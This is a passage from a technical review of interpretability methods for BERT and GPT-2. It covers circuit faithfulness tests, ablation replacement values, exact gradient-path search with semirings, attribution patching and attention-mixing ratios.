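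Omitted components can account for such errors. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add back to the GPT-2 circuit. Adding them raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 points. In BERT, the obvious components to add back are the patterns of words with negative influence, which Lu and colleagues had already extracted but left out of the test.

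#### Performance and resemblance

Earlier work on circuits had separated the two aims. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, start from the ratio

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a score difference, $\mathcal{C}$ the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything deleted. One of their measures rewards a high $f$ and the other a small distance between $f$ and 1, each averaged over circuits of many sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the second for explaining everything a model does, including behaviour that nobody wants.

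Lu and colleagues' test belongs with the first. To illustrate, we can put the gender accuracies into the formula, with guessing as the empty model, which gives $f = (.99 - .50)/(.73 - .50) \approx 2.1$. This score is excellent as a measure of performance, but as a measure of resemblance to the full model it is slightly worse than deleting the whole model, since 2.1 is further from 1 than 0 is.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use a stricter criterion, that a circuit should outperform the full model as often as the model outperforms it. Two circuits that researchers had built into small models passed, but all four circuits found in trained models failed. A BERT reduced to the pattern would very likely fail too, since deleting the words that oppose the correct answer should raise its score in most sentences. Shi and colleagues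 stress that the failed circuits were still far better than random ones.

#### A control for the label

The fixed templates offer a simple way to avoid using the label. One could choose a single set of nodes for a template from half of its sentences, including words with positive and negative influence, and then test that set on the other half. The set would include the subject's position, and also the second noun's if that noun mattered often enough, whether or not it helped in a particular sentence. Measuring how often the results match BERT's own answers, with a separate count for its errors, would show how much of BERT's behaviour the set reproduces.

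A second control would only need to reverse the sign, keeping the words that favour the *wrong* answer. If BERT then gave the wrong answer 98% of the time, the original result would mostly reflect the choice of words. If BERT often still gave the right answer, the paths for that answer would have to be robust, and the original result would mean more.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also checked whether a circuit is specific to its task. They deleted circuits from five newer language models and compared the damage with that from deleting random sets of the same size and type. Deleting the circuits usually did more damage. But with one of their two search methods, deleting another task's circuit did almost as much damage as deleting the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 points. Lu and colleagues have no comparable result for BERT, so their patterns might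 include positions that any task would need.

### What zeros do inside BERT

Deleting a vector means replacing it with another, and a vector of zeros is an odd choice for BERT because the layers above never had to process one in training. Each layer ends with layer normalization, which gives the numbers at every position a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. In the 6-layer model, which has 512 numbers per position, the vector's length before the scale and shift is about $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$, compared with 0 for a vector of zeros.

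Zeroing a word also doesn't remove it from the attention calculation. Suppose that a head at [MASK] gives the subject a raw score of 3 and ten other positions a score of −1. After the softmax, the subject's weight is

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + 10e^{-1}} \approx .85$$

If we now zero the other ten vectors, their keys and scores also become zero, ignoring the constants that BERT adds to its keys and queries. Since $e^0 = 1$, deleting these competing words lowers the subject's attention weight to $e^3/(e^3 + 10) \approx .67$.

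Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish these two kinds of damage as deletion, which removes information the model needs, and "spoofing", which inserts misleading or inconsistent information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant value that harms the model least. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, the loss from this optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss from zeros, 33.0% of the loss from the component's average value, and 17.7% of the loss from resampling, which uses the component's value from another input. This suggests that most of the harm from zeroing a typical component does not come from losing the information it carried.

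This partly supports Lu and colleagues' case. If zeros mainly do damage, a model that still scores .98 has passed a harder test than necessary, and they make a similar point when they call the procedure "highly invasive". The random sets used the same zeros and scored about .55, so zeros don't produce correct answers on their own.

But zeroing can also improve performance. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies attention heads in multilingual models, found that some sets of heads scored well when everything else was zeroed, even though removing those same heads did comparatively little harm. The paper's explanation is that other heads can do the same work, or that zeroing removes heads that interfere. The second possibility is consistent with BERT improving when it loses its attractors. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han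 and colleagues, 2025) illustrates another danger with constructed examples in which unnatural internal values activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, yet the output still seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

#### Averages and borrowed values

The values that replace the deleted parts also affect what the kept part has to do. An average over sentences of the same type removes what varies between them, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, but preserves what they share. Zeros remove both. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows the effect in a tiny network whose algorithm is known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The network needs that connection, so it belongs to the circuit, if the replacement values are zeros, but not if they come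 from another input, which has the same positions. In BERT, using zeros tests whether the pattern can handle the whole sentence, including the fact that a verb is due, while using averages tests only whether it carries the number of the subject.

Such choices can change the conclusion about a circuit. The researchers who found the best-known circuit in GPT-2 reported that it recovered 87% of the model's score difference. When Miller and colleagues re-tested it, some reasonable variations of the test gave well over 100%. But the effect depends on the task. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found that replacing the deleted parts with zeros or with averages gave similar results for one group of text-editing operations but not for another, and Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions whichever they used.

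For the BERT results, the comparison between methods may be more vulnerable than the scores themselves. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the usual test ranks the one that better reproduces the model's answers on new prompts higher. On a task where GPT-2 has to complete a later year than the one given, the test ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and in 53.4% with zeros. They also used resampling to determine which circuit was better, which gives that method an advantage, but an error rate of 53.4% is still no better than chance. Zeros aren't always the worst option. On the task with Mary and John, in pairs that included the published circuit, the test was wrong in 3.9% of cases with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

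Lu and colleagues replaced deleted nodes only with zeros when they compared patterns with conductance, so the patterns' 9-point lead might shrink, grow or reverse with another replacement. They also measure a word's influence against [MASK], which they treat as a word with no information, so values from a sentence in which [MASK] replaces the other words would match the measurement better than zeros do.

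Researchers still disagree about the best replacement. Mueller and colleagues favour values borrowed from a matched input, since the component really takes those values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that borrowed values made it easier to get good scores but led to less satisfying circuits. It uses averages instead, while acknowledging that these can also push a model outside its normal range.

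For subject-verb agreement, a matched input is easy to find. To test a pattern for "the author that the guard likes [MASK] young", one could fill the deleted nodes with their values from "the authors that the guard likes [MASK] young". Any information about the subject's number outside the pattern would then push BERT towards "are". If BERT still predicted "is", that would be much stronger evidence for the pattern than the same prediction with the deleted nodes set to zero.

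## An exact search for the strongest gradient path

A deletion test evaluates only the path the search returned, so it can't show whether a stronger one exists. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues present a search that always finds the strongest path in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*. Its computation grows no faster with network size than that of an ordinary gradient. They had to change the definition of a path to guarantee this result.

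### Backpropagation with a maximum

Du and colleagues start from a graph with one node for every elementary operation, such as an addition, a multiplication or an exponential. As in the LSTM, each path contributes the product of the derivatives along its edges, and the gradient is the sum over all paths. For example, in $f(x, y) = e^x + (x - y)\,y$ at $x = 0$ and $y = 2$, the input $x$ reaches the output by two paths. The path through the exponential contributes 1, and the path through the subtraction and multiplication contributes 1 × 2 = 2. The gradient with respect to $x$ is their sum, 3.

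Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, computes this sum without listing the paths. It starts at the output and works backwards, storing one number at each node, the sum over all paths from that node to the output. It processes each edge only once, so the work is proportional to the number of edges, however many paths there are.

Du and colleagues keep this procedure but replace the addition with a maximum. We can try it on the small graph where the greedy search failed. Each path in that graph runs from $s$ through $a_1$ or $a_2$, then $b_1$ or $b_2$, to $t$. The edges from $a_1$ to $b_1$ and $b_2$ have derivatives of 4 and −3, and those from $a_2$ have derivatives of 1.5 and 0.5. All other edges have a derivative of 1.

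| Node | Ordinary backpropagation | With a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ and $b_2$ | 1 each | 1 each |
| $a_1$ | 4 − 3 = 1 | max(4, −3) = 4 |
| $a_2$ | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | max(1.5, 0.5) = 1.5 |
| $s$ | 1 + 2 = 3 | max(4, 1.5) = 4 |

If every node also records which option was strongest, we can trace the strongest path, which runs through $a_1$ and $b_1$ and has an influence of 4. The greedy search found a path with an influence of 1.5 because its first step compared the sums, 1 and 2.

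The shortcut works because $a(b + c) = ab + ac$, which lets backpropagation multiply a whole bundle of routes by the derivative of the edge that leads into it. Other pairs of operations follow the same rule. A semiring is a set of values with two operations, one acting as addition and the other as multiplication, where multiplication distributes over addition. (Each operation also needs a neutral element, like 0 and 1 in ordinary arithmetic, and multiplying by the "zero" must give "zero".) When the maximum replaces addition, the rule becomes $a \cdot \max(b, c) = \max(ab, ac)$.

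### Negative derivatives

This rule fails if $a$ is negative. Suppose the edge from $s$ to $a_1$ has a derivative of −2 instead of 1. The two paths through $a_1$ now have the values −2 × 4 = −8 and −2 × −3 = 6, so the second is the strongest path in the graph. But the table stores only the 4 at $a_1$, so the search would miss this path.

The main text of the paper defines the maximum version over all real numbers, so it isn't strictly a semiring. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) allows only non-negative multipliers in its versions for finding the best few options. Du and colleagues solve the problem in an appendix by storing the most positive and most negative values at each node, which swap roles when an edge has a negative derivative. In the example, $a_1$ stores 4 and −3, which become −8 and 6 at $s$. The path through $a_2$ and $b_1$ still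 has a value of 1.5, so the search correctly returns 6.

The same pass also finds the path with the most negative value, here −8. Lu and colleagues would need a second run to find both paths.

Another option is to ignore signs and search for the paths with the largest absolute values. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) do this in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* for networks that process molecules and other graphs, continuing down the ranking until they have enough positive paths.

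### Single numbers at a single input

Du and colleagues use the same quantity of interest as Lu and colleagues. They describe it as the difference in log probability between the two verb forms, which equals the difference in scores because the softmax divides both forms by the same total. But the paths differ in two ways.

Lu and colleagues average the derivatives over 50 points between [MASK] and the real word, whereas Du and colleagues take them only at the real sentence. Using a single point makes the exact search possible, but it brings back the problem of flat stretches, where a derivative of zero can hide a large effect. Du and colleagues also don't multiply by the distance from a baseline, so a path's value measures sensitivity rather than a share of the change in the output.

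The other difference is that every number inside a vector is a separate node. In the 6-layer BERT, each position has 512 numbers, so even if we count only the numbers passed between layers, about $10^{24}$ paths lead from "author" to the score in the 11-token example sentence. Suppose one position carries a single path worth 3 and another carries 512 paths worth 0.1 each. The exact search chooses the first, although the second carries 51.2 in total. Xiong and colleagues warn of the same mismatch between paths through neurons and paths through whole nodes.

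The exact search solves a related but different problem, so it doesn't show how often guided pattern refinement, the greedy search of Lu and colleagues, finds the best path through word positions.

Du and colleagues also describe the earlier work inconsistently. Their introduction says that Lu and colleagues' algorithm for BERT takes exponential time, but a page later they correctly say that the exhaustive count was for the LSTM and that the BERT study used an approximation. Lu and colleagues call their own search greedy and polynomial, and for "author" it needs only 55 comparisons to choose the word positions. The advantage of the new search is therefore that it is guaranteed to find the strongest path.

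It isn't fast in practice either. Standard software has no option to replace the sum, so Du and colleagues wrote their own library. With it, running ordinary backpropagation and their two variants on one sentence can take several minutes. The greedy search took about half a minute, but it ran on a graphics card.

### A task with an expected answer

Before applying the method to BERT, Du and colleagues tested it on a task where they could predict which parts of the model should matter. The input is a sequence of ten numbers, and the model has to decide whether the first number appears again. They trained a transformer with one layer and two attention heads on 10,000 random sequences until it made no errors on the validation data.

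The natural solution is to compare the first token with all the others. Attention does this by matching one token's query against the other tokens' keys. They therefore expected the strongest paths to run through the first token's query and the other tokens' keys, especially the repeated token's key. The results matched this expectation, and the repeated token's key had the largest value.

This is better evidence than a plausible-looking drawing, because they stated the expected result in advance and the search could have contradicted it. A transformer could also make the comparison the other way round, with queries from the later tokens and a key from the first. But they didn't delete the query or key to confirm that this model depends on it. A one-layer network is also an easy test for a method meant to trace paths through many layers.

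### The subject's path in natural sentences

For BERT, Du and colleagues drew 1,000 sentences from Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia collection. They dropped those where BERT splits the subject or an attractor into several pieces, which left 670. All contain at least one attractor, as in "all the other albums produced by this band [MASK] their own article", where "have" is correct and "has" is wrong.

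At each layer, they compared the strongest path through the skip connection with the strongest ones through the query, the key and the value. For the subject, the path through the skip connection was strongest in every layer except the last, where all of the gradient went through attention, 76% of it through the keys. The paths from attractors followed a similar trend but had smaller values, especially in the keys.

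This agrees with the route that Lu and colleagues drew for "farmer" and "farmers", which stays at the subject's position for five layers and then moves to [MASK]. Du and colleagues partly replicated that result using different software, a different definition of a path, and natural sentences instead of templates. But both teams used the same 6-layer model, so their agreement isn't evidence about other BERTs. In BERT-base, Hao and Linzen used interventions and found the move at around layer 9 of 12. Du and colleagues didn't report which attention head the path uses, so head 5 remains unconfirmed.

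The last layer adds less support than it seems to. The score depends only on the final vector at [MASK], and the subject's skip connection and query in that layer affect only the subject's final vector. Any influence still at the subject must therefore reach [MASK] through the subject's key or value. Du and colleagues note that across all tokens the skip connection dominates in the last layer too, and conclude that the switch to attention is specific to nouns. A simpler explanation is that "all tokens" includes [MASK], the only position whose skip connection in that layer leads to the score.

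The path stays with the subject through the first five layers, which BERT's design doesn't dictate. The search does favor the skip connection, though, because it follows single numbers. The skip connection passes each number straight to the matching number above, with a derivative of 1 before normalization, whereas attention spreads the effect over many small weights. If 64 paths through a head contributed 0.02 each, attention would carry 1.28 in total, but the search would still choose the skip connection because its single path contributes 1. This advantage is about the same in every layer, so it doesn't explain why the path moves so late.

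The strongest path also doesn't have to carry most of the information. A direct path could be stronger than any other single path while the indirect paths together matter more, which would fit the attention-blocking results of Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues.

#### Keys or values

The 76% is the new result. Changing the subject's value changes what [MASK] receives from the subject, while changing its key changes how much weight the subject gets relative to other words. Du and colleagues speculate that BERT's success depends on weighting the subject and the attractors correctly.

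That is plausible for sentences with attractors, but it doesn't mean that the keys carry the subject's number to [MASK]. Giving the subject more weight favours the right verb only if the subject's value vector already favours that verb.

The search may also overstate the influence of paths through the keys, which, unlike paths through the values, pass through the softmax. A word's raw score $e$ affects its attention weight $w$ in two ways. Raising $e$ raises the numerator of the softmax, which contributes $w$ to the derivative, and the denominator, which contributes $-w^2$. At $w = 0.95$, these are 0.95 and about −0.90, so the actual derivative is about 0.05. If the software splits the softmax into elementary operations, the search follows the path through the numerator and ignores the one through the denominator, which makes the effect look twenty times larger than it is.

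### A failed prediction about entropy

Du and colleagues also used a third version of backpropagation to measure how widely the gradient spreads over the paths. If $g(p)$ is the product of derivatives along path $p$, then

$$H = -\sum_{p} \frac{|g(p)|}{Z} \log \frac{|g(p)|}{Z} \qquad\quad Z = \sum_{p} |g(p)|$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if one path carries everything and highest if all paths are equally strong. In the original small graph, the four paths have absolute values of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, so $H$ is 1.71 bits out of a possible 2.

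To avoid listing the paths, each edge with derivative $w$ carries the pair $\langle |w|,\, |w|\log|w| \rangle$. Pairs add entry by entry and multiply by the rule

$$\langle a, b\rangle \otimes \langle c, d\rangle = \langle ac,\; ad + bc\rangle$$

This rule works because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. At the end of the backward pass, the two entries are $Z$ and $\sum_p |g(p)| \log |g(p)|$, and the entropy is $\log Z$ minus the ratio of the second entry to the first.

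They expected harder tasks to have higher entropy, because the model would need more of its paths. To test this, they trained two-layer transformers on artificial tasks, such as checking whether a sequence contains certain numbers or counting its 1s. They measured difficulty by training on growing portions of the data and adding up the losses.

The results were "clear evidence" against the hypothesis. Entropy seemed to fall as difficulty rose in tasks with two possible answers, while in the counting tasks it first fell and then rose. The researchers suggest that a model uses fewer paths as a task gets harder, until the task is so hard that it needs more of the network again, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data.

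A second test used BERT and 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with one to four attractors. Longer sentences have more paths and therefore higher entropy, so Du and colleagues compared only sentences of similar length. They found almost no correlation between entropy and the number of attractors. This is a weaker test because attractors may not make a sentence much harder for BERT. In Goldberg's experiment, BERT did equally well with one attractor and with four.

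The failure shows that an intuitive link between concentrated paths and easy tasks may not hold when tested on more than a handful of tasks. It doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' correlation between pattern entropy and performance, which concerns a different quantity.

### From paths to edges

Most later work scores individual edges, which takes less computation than searching for paths. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its attention heads, feed-forward networks, input and output. Researchers can test one edge by running the model on "the keys on the cabinet" and replacing what passes along that edge with its value from "the key on the cabinet". Edge attribution patching estimates the results of this test for all edges at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass.

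The estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that it explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). A derivative at one input is again part of the problem, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solve it by adding integrated gradients:

$$\text{score}(u, v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

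Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ for the original and altered sentences, and $L$ is the loss. The derivative is with respect to the input of component $v$, averaged over $m$ points between the two sentences' input vectors $z'$ and $z$. They found five points were enough.

Subject-verb agreement was one of the tasks where this made a large difference. With plain gradients, the selected edges reproduced none of GPT-2's preference for the correct verb until the selection reached 1,000 edges, partly because many of the selected heads had no selected inputs and had to be removed. Averaging avoided this failure. Averaging the derivatives at only the two end points did about as well as the five-point version in five other tasks, but not in agreement. This is a reason for caution about Du and colleagues' result, which depends on one derivative per sentence for the same kind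 of task, although the evidence comes from edges in a different model.

Li and Subramani still use the method, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as a remedy for flat gradients. But an edge's score combines all the paths through that edge, so a set of high-scoring edges may not form a strong path, or any path. For this reason, *MINAR* (2026) builds its circuits from complete paths between input and output. Hanna and colleagues choose connected edges greedily and think that finding the best connected set exactly is probably intractable.

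Searches for whole paths have mostly stayed greedy too. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) extends paths one step at a time and keeps only the strongest few at each length. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) works backwards from the output and keeps the important connections at each step.

### Exact search after 2023

*RIFT* (2026) also uses an exact search to find which words in a prompt an answer depends on, but it measures routes by attention rather than by gradients. In 94 to 100% of prompts, the best route from the word containing the answer reached the final position in a single jump, much like the subject's route in BERT.

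Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, combine exact search with averaged derivatives. Lu and colleagues had pointed out that dynamic programming can't do this, because the best way to reach a node depends on what comes after it. Liu and colleagues instead calculate a ceiling for each partial path, which none of its completions can exceed:

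$$|C_p| \;\le\; \sum_{t} |v_t|\, R(t)$$

$C_p$ is the influence of a completed path $p$, and $v_t$ is the partial path's product of derivatives at point $t$, including that point's weight in the average and the distance from the baseline. $R(t)$ is the largest absolute product of any continuation at that point. A backward pass that takes maximums can compute it. The search always extends the partial path with the highest ceiling. Once a completed path's influence exceeds every remaining ceiling, no unexplored path can be stronger.

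In the earlier two-point example, route A had derivatives of 3 and 0, route B had 1 and 1, and the edge after them had 0 and 4. The ceilings are (3 × 0 + 0 × 4)/2 = 0 for A and (1 × 0 + 1 × 4)/2 = 2 for B. The search therefore follows B, which dynamic programming would have discarded.

This search took 11 minutes on a laptop to find the 100,000 strongest of about $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ paths in a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons that recognizes handwritten digits. It is not guaranteed to stay fast in larger networks. Liu and colleagues also tested searches that pick the most important neurons layer by layer, in a three-layer network with over a billion paths. To include all the strongest paths they wanted, such a search had to list about 10,000 times as many. Lu and colleagues' search keeps just one path, although it takes account of the nodes it has already chosen.

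The single best path is unlikely to explain much at this level of detail. In the three-layer network, just under 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output, but that could still be more than a million paths. Strong positive and negative paths also often cancelled each other.

The search is harder to apply to a language model. Liu and colleagues estimate that one matrix of derivatives between two layers of GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. Using whole word vectors as nodes would reduce the number of paths but make tight ceilings harder to calculate.

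For whole vectors, Xiong and colleagues use an approximate search that chooses the best continuation from each node as if all the numbers in its vector mattered equally to the layers below. They checked it against a full enumeration on small examples, including sentences from film reviews. It usually found the strongest paths, but its accuracy was low with one of their scoring rules, so the method would need the same check on BERT.

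## How much passes through attention and how much through skip connections

The greedy search and the exact search both returned paths that run mostly along skip connections. Across all seven tasks, skip connections make up 75.4% of the attention-level nodes in Lu and colleagues' patterns, about three times the share of attention heads. They suggest that this is why researchers can remove many heads from a model with little loss, since important information "may not flow through attentions at all".

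A path from any word except [MASK] must pass through at least one attention head, because only heads carry information between positions. At most 5 of the 6 steps in a path from "author", or 83%, can therefore be skip connections. In the 12-layer sentiment model the limit is 11 of 12, or 92%, but this raises the overall limit only slightly because the 6,000 grammar sentences far outnumber the 220 reviews. The path that starts at [MASK] can use skip connections at every step. Across all the sentences and reviews, skip connections can make up at most about 85% of the steps.

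When a path stays at the same word for a step, a random choice among eight heads and one skip connection would pick the skip connection 11% of the time. In a sentence of 11 tokens, a random choice among all 89 routes into a position would pick it about 1.1% of the time. So 75.4% is far above chance and not far below the maximum.

But chance is a weak standard here. The search compares the skip connection with one head at a time, so, as in the exact search, a single strong route can be chosen even when many weaker ones together carry more. The count therefore measures how often a skip connection is the strongest single route, not the proportion of information that skip connections carry. The paths it covers also account for only about a fifth of the influence in the grammar tasks, and far less for sentiment.

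If the pooled figure holds for the 6-layer model, an average path uses about 1.5 heads. The extra half is arguably the more interesting part of the result, given the skip connection's advantage. Some words evidently influence the prediction through another word, as "that" did in the farmer sentence with a plural subject. Others may use a head that reads from its own position, and the two cases can't be told apart from the pooled figure.

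### Attention rollout and the half-and-half rule

Attention weights contain no entry for the skip connection, so a method that traces information by attention weights has to add one. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, does this with a fixed rule. It averages the weights of all heads in layer $\ell$ to get a matrix $A_\ell$, then gives half the total to attention and half to the skip connection:

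$$W_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I \qquad\quad R = W_L \cdots W_2\, W_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents each position keeping its own vector. The entry of $R$ for [MASK] and "author" is the sum of the weights of all routes between them, where a route's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If every position in a two-layer model gives itself an attention weight of 0.2, and [MASK] also gives 0.2 to "author", then staying has a weight of 0.6 and moving from "author" to [MASK] has a weight of 0.1. The move can happen in either layer, so the two direct routes contribute 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12, and routes through other words add to this.

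Lu and colleagues built their attention-based pattern from the same matrices, but kept only the path with the largest product. Dynamic programming can find this path exactly.

The half-and-half rule largely determines what such a path looks like. Staying at the same position always has a weight of at least 0.5, while moving has at most 0.5 and usually much less, since each position divides its attention among all the tokens. The path takes a detour through another word only if the product of the detour's two attention weights exceeds the direct weight. Two weights of 0.3, for example, give 0.09, which is more than a direct weight of 0.05 but less than one of 0.1. The path will therefore stay at the same position in most layers, whether or not BERT's skip connections carry anything useful.

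An attention-based path will also tend to move in whichever layer [MASK] attends most to the word, even if the head there makes little use of it. This may partly explain why the attention-based patterns did so badly in the deletion test. A path that moves too early leaves out the subject's vector in layers where the prediction still depends on it.

### Where patterns and attention weights agree

Lu and colleagues define the alignment rate as how often the head an influence pattern uses, when it uses one, is the head with the largest attention weight between those two positions. The rate was .57 to .59 in the four agreement tasks, .46 and .53 for the reflexives, and .34 for sentiment. The sentiment model has 12 heads instead of 8, so its chance level is .08 rather than .125. All seven rates are roughly four times chance.

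Partial agreement is what one would expect, because the derivative through a head depends on more than the attention weight. If the head's output at position $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, with attention weights $a_{ij}$ and value vectors $v_j$, its derivative with respect to the vector $x_j$ at another position is

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x_j} + \sum_k \frac{\partial a_{ik}}{\partial x_j}\, v_k$$

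A large $a_{ij}$ makes the derivative larger, which favours the head with the most attention. But the effect also depends on the head's value matrix, and some heads shrink their inputs far more than others. The sum over $k$ is the effect of the word's key on the attention weights. This effect may be large, since Du and colleagues' strongest paths in the last layer mostly went through keys. The feed-forward network and normalization then transform the result before it reaches the next layer.

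### Measuring the vectors themselves

Attention rollout assumes a fixed 50% split, which can be tested. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measures how much of each position's new vector comes from other words and how much from the position's own previous vector. The method uses the values the model computes on a normal run, without derivatives or a search for a path.

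It works by splitting the output of the attention block into one piece per word. Head $h$ turns a vector $x$ into

$$f^{h}(x) = (x W_V^{h} + b_V^{h})\, W_O^{h}$$

and multiplies the result by an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}^{h}$. Here $W_V^h$ and $b_V^h$ produce the value vector, and $W_O^h$ is the head's part of the matrix that combines all heads. Adding up these pieces and the skip connection's copy of $x_i$ gives the total that enters layer normalization.

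Normalization looks like an obstacle, since it acts on the total rather than on each piece. But it subtracts the mean, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. It then divides by the standard deviation $s$ of the total, which is the same number for every piece, and multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$. Each piece $u$ therefore becomes

$$g(u) = \frac{u - \text{mean}(u)}{s} \odot \gamma$$

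and the transformed pieces add up exactly to the block's output, apart from a learned constant. Grouping them gives a context part $c_i$ and an own part $o_i$:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} g\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{ij}^{h} f^{h}(x_j)\Big) \qquad o_i = g\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{ii}^{h} f^{h}(x_i)\Big) + g(x_i)$$

The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i\rVert}{\lVert c_i\rVert + \lVert o_i\rVert}$$

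If the context part has length 2 and the own part length 8, the ratio is 20%. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated it for 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 122 tokens, and compared it with simpler measures:

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention, using vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights with the half-and-half rule | 48.6% | 47.9% |
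| Attention and skip connection, using vector lengths | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Attention, skip connection and normalization, using vector lengths | 18.8% | 16.2% |

(RoBERTa is a model with almost the same design as BERT but a different training recipe.)

We learn little about BERT from the 97.1% figure, because with 122 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would give 99% to other words. The rule halves 97.1% to get 48.6%, so its result could never exceed 50%. By contrast, the full measure hardly depends on the length of the text. It was between 18.3% and 18.8% on all four datasets, including film reviews and news sentences of only 20 to 25 tokens, where attention weights gave about 92%.

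### Why the context part is so short

Kobayashi and colleagues give three reasons why attention contributes less than the skip connection. First, heads often give most of their attention to tokens whose transformed vectors are short. If a head gives 90% of its weight to [SEP] with a vector of length 0.1 and 10% to a noun with a vector of length 5, [SEP] contributes 0.09 and the noun 0.5. Second, the value and output matrices shrink vectors slightly, to an estimated 0.88 of their original length in BERT-base. Third, the learned scale in layer normalization reduces the attention block's contribution more than the skip connection's.

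The drop to 22.3% is probably due more to the attention weight that goes to short vectors than to the matrices shrinking vectors. Shrinking by a factor of 0.88 can't explain much of the drop, and the pattern isn't consistent across models. RoBERTa-base's matrices lengthen vectors by an estimated 30%, yet it mixes in less context than RoBERTa-large, whose matrices shrink them.

The low ratio is robust. Kobayashi and colleagues report testing 32 models, including BERTs of several sizes, two RoBERTas and 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points. The 25 copies averaged 17.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Models with fewer layers mix more in each layer, with ratios rising from 14.9% in BERT-large to 27.2% in a 4-layer BERT and 37.3% in a 2-layer one. They didn't test Lu and colleagues' 6-layer BERT, but an 8-layer BERT with vectors of the same size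 had a ratio of 18.7%, so a value between 19% and 27% seems likely for the 6-layer model.

These ratios help explain the 75.4%. Suppose a quarter of the new vector comes from context. In an 11-token sentence, that quarter is split among 80 routes, from ten other tokens through eight heads, so an average route contributes about 0.3% of the vector. A search for the strongest single route would then take the skip connection almost whenever it could.

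#### The exception at [MASK]

In BERT-base, the mixing ratio tends to fall with depth, but [MASK] is an exception. In the middle and later layers, context contributes 19 to 30% at [MASK], compared with 15 to 20% for tokens overall. Kobayashi and colleagues also found relatively high ratios for [MASK] in their other models and datasets. This makes sense because an ordinary word's position already contains most of what BERT needs to reproduce that word, while the information needed to predict a masked word has to come from elsewhere. The timing also fits Hao and Linzen's interventions, in which the subject's number reached the verb position only in the later layers.

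Common words also took in more context than rare ones in BERT-base, but this relation disappeared in the 8-layer BERT and reversed in the 4-layer one. It is therefore probably too inconsistent to explain the farmer drawings, though in BERT-base it might mean that a noun like "farmer" keeps more of its own vector than "the" or "that".

### Small shares add up over layers

With a ratio of 18.8% per layer, roughly 8% of the original word remains after 12 layers, if each layer keeps 81.2% ($0.812^{12} \approx 8\%$). This estimate is rough because lengths of vectors don't multiply exactly like this, some of a word's information returns to its position from other words, and the ratio ignores the feed-forward networks. It still shows how much the half-and-half rule matters, since keeping 51.4% at each layer would leave about 0.03%, more than two hundred times less.

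Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, observed the accumulation directly. For each head in BERT-base, they calculated how sensitive its output was to each vector entering the layer, and then to each *original* input vector. They measured sensitivity by the size of the derivative and divided it by the total, so that the shares for one output add up to 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial o_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial o_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

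Within a single layer, these shares closely matched the attention weights, with a correlation above .85 for 90% of heads on 1,800 examples of up to 64 tokens. The correlation fell quickly when the same outputs were traced back to the input words. After four layers it was below .5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below .25.

Attention weights can show which vectors a head reads, but in deeper layers they're a poor guide to which words the head depends on. For example, [SEP] is only a punctuation-like marker, but by the middle layers the vector at [SEP] contains context from the whole text, so a head that attends to it is collecting information from many words.

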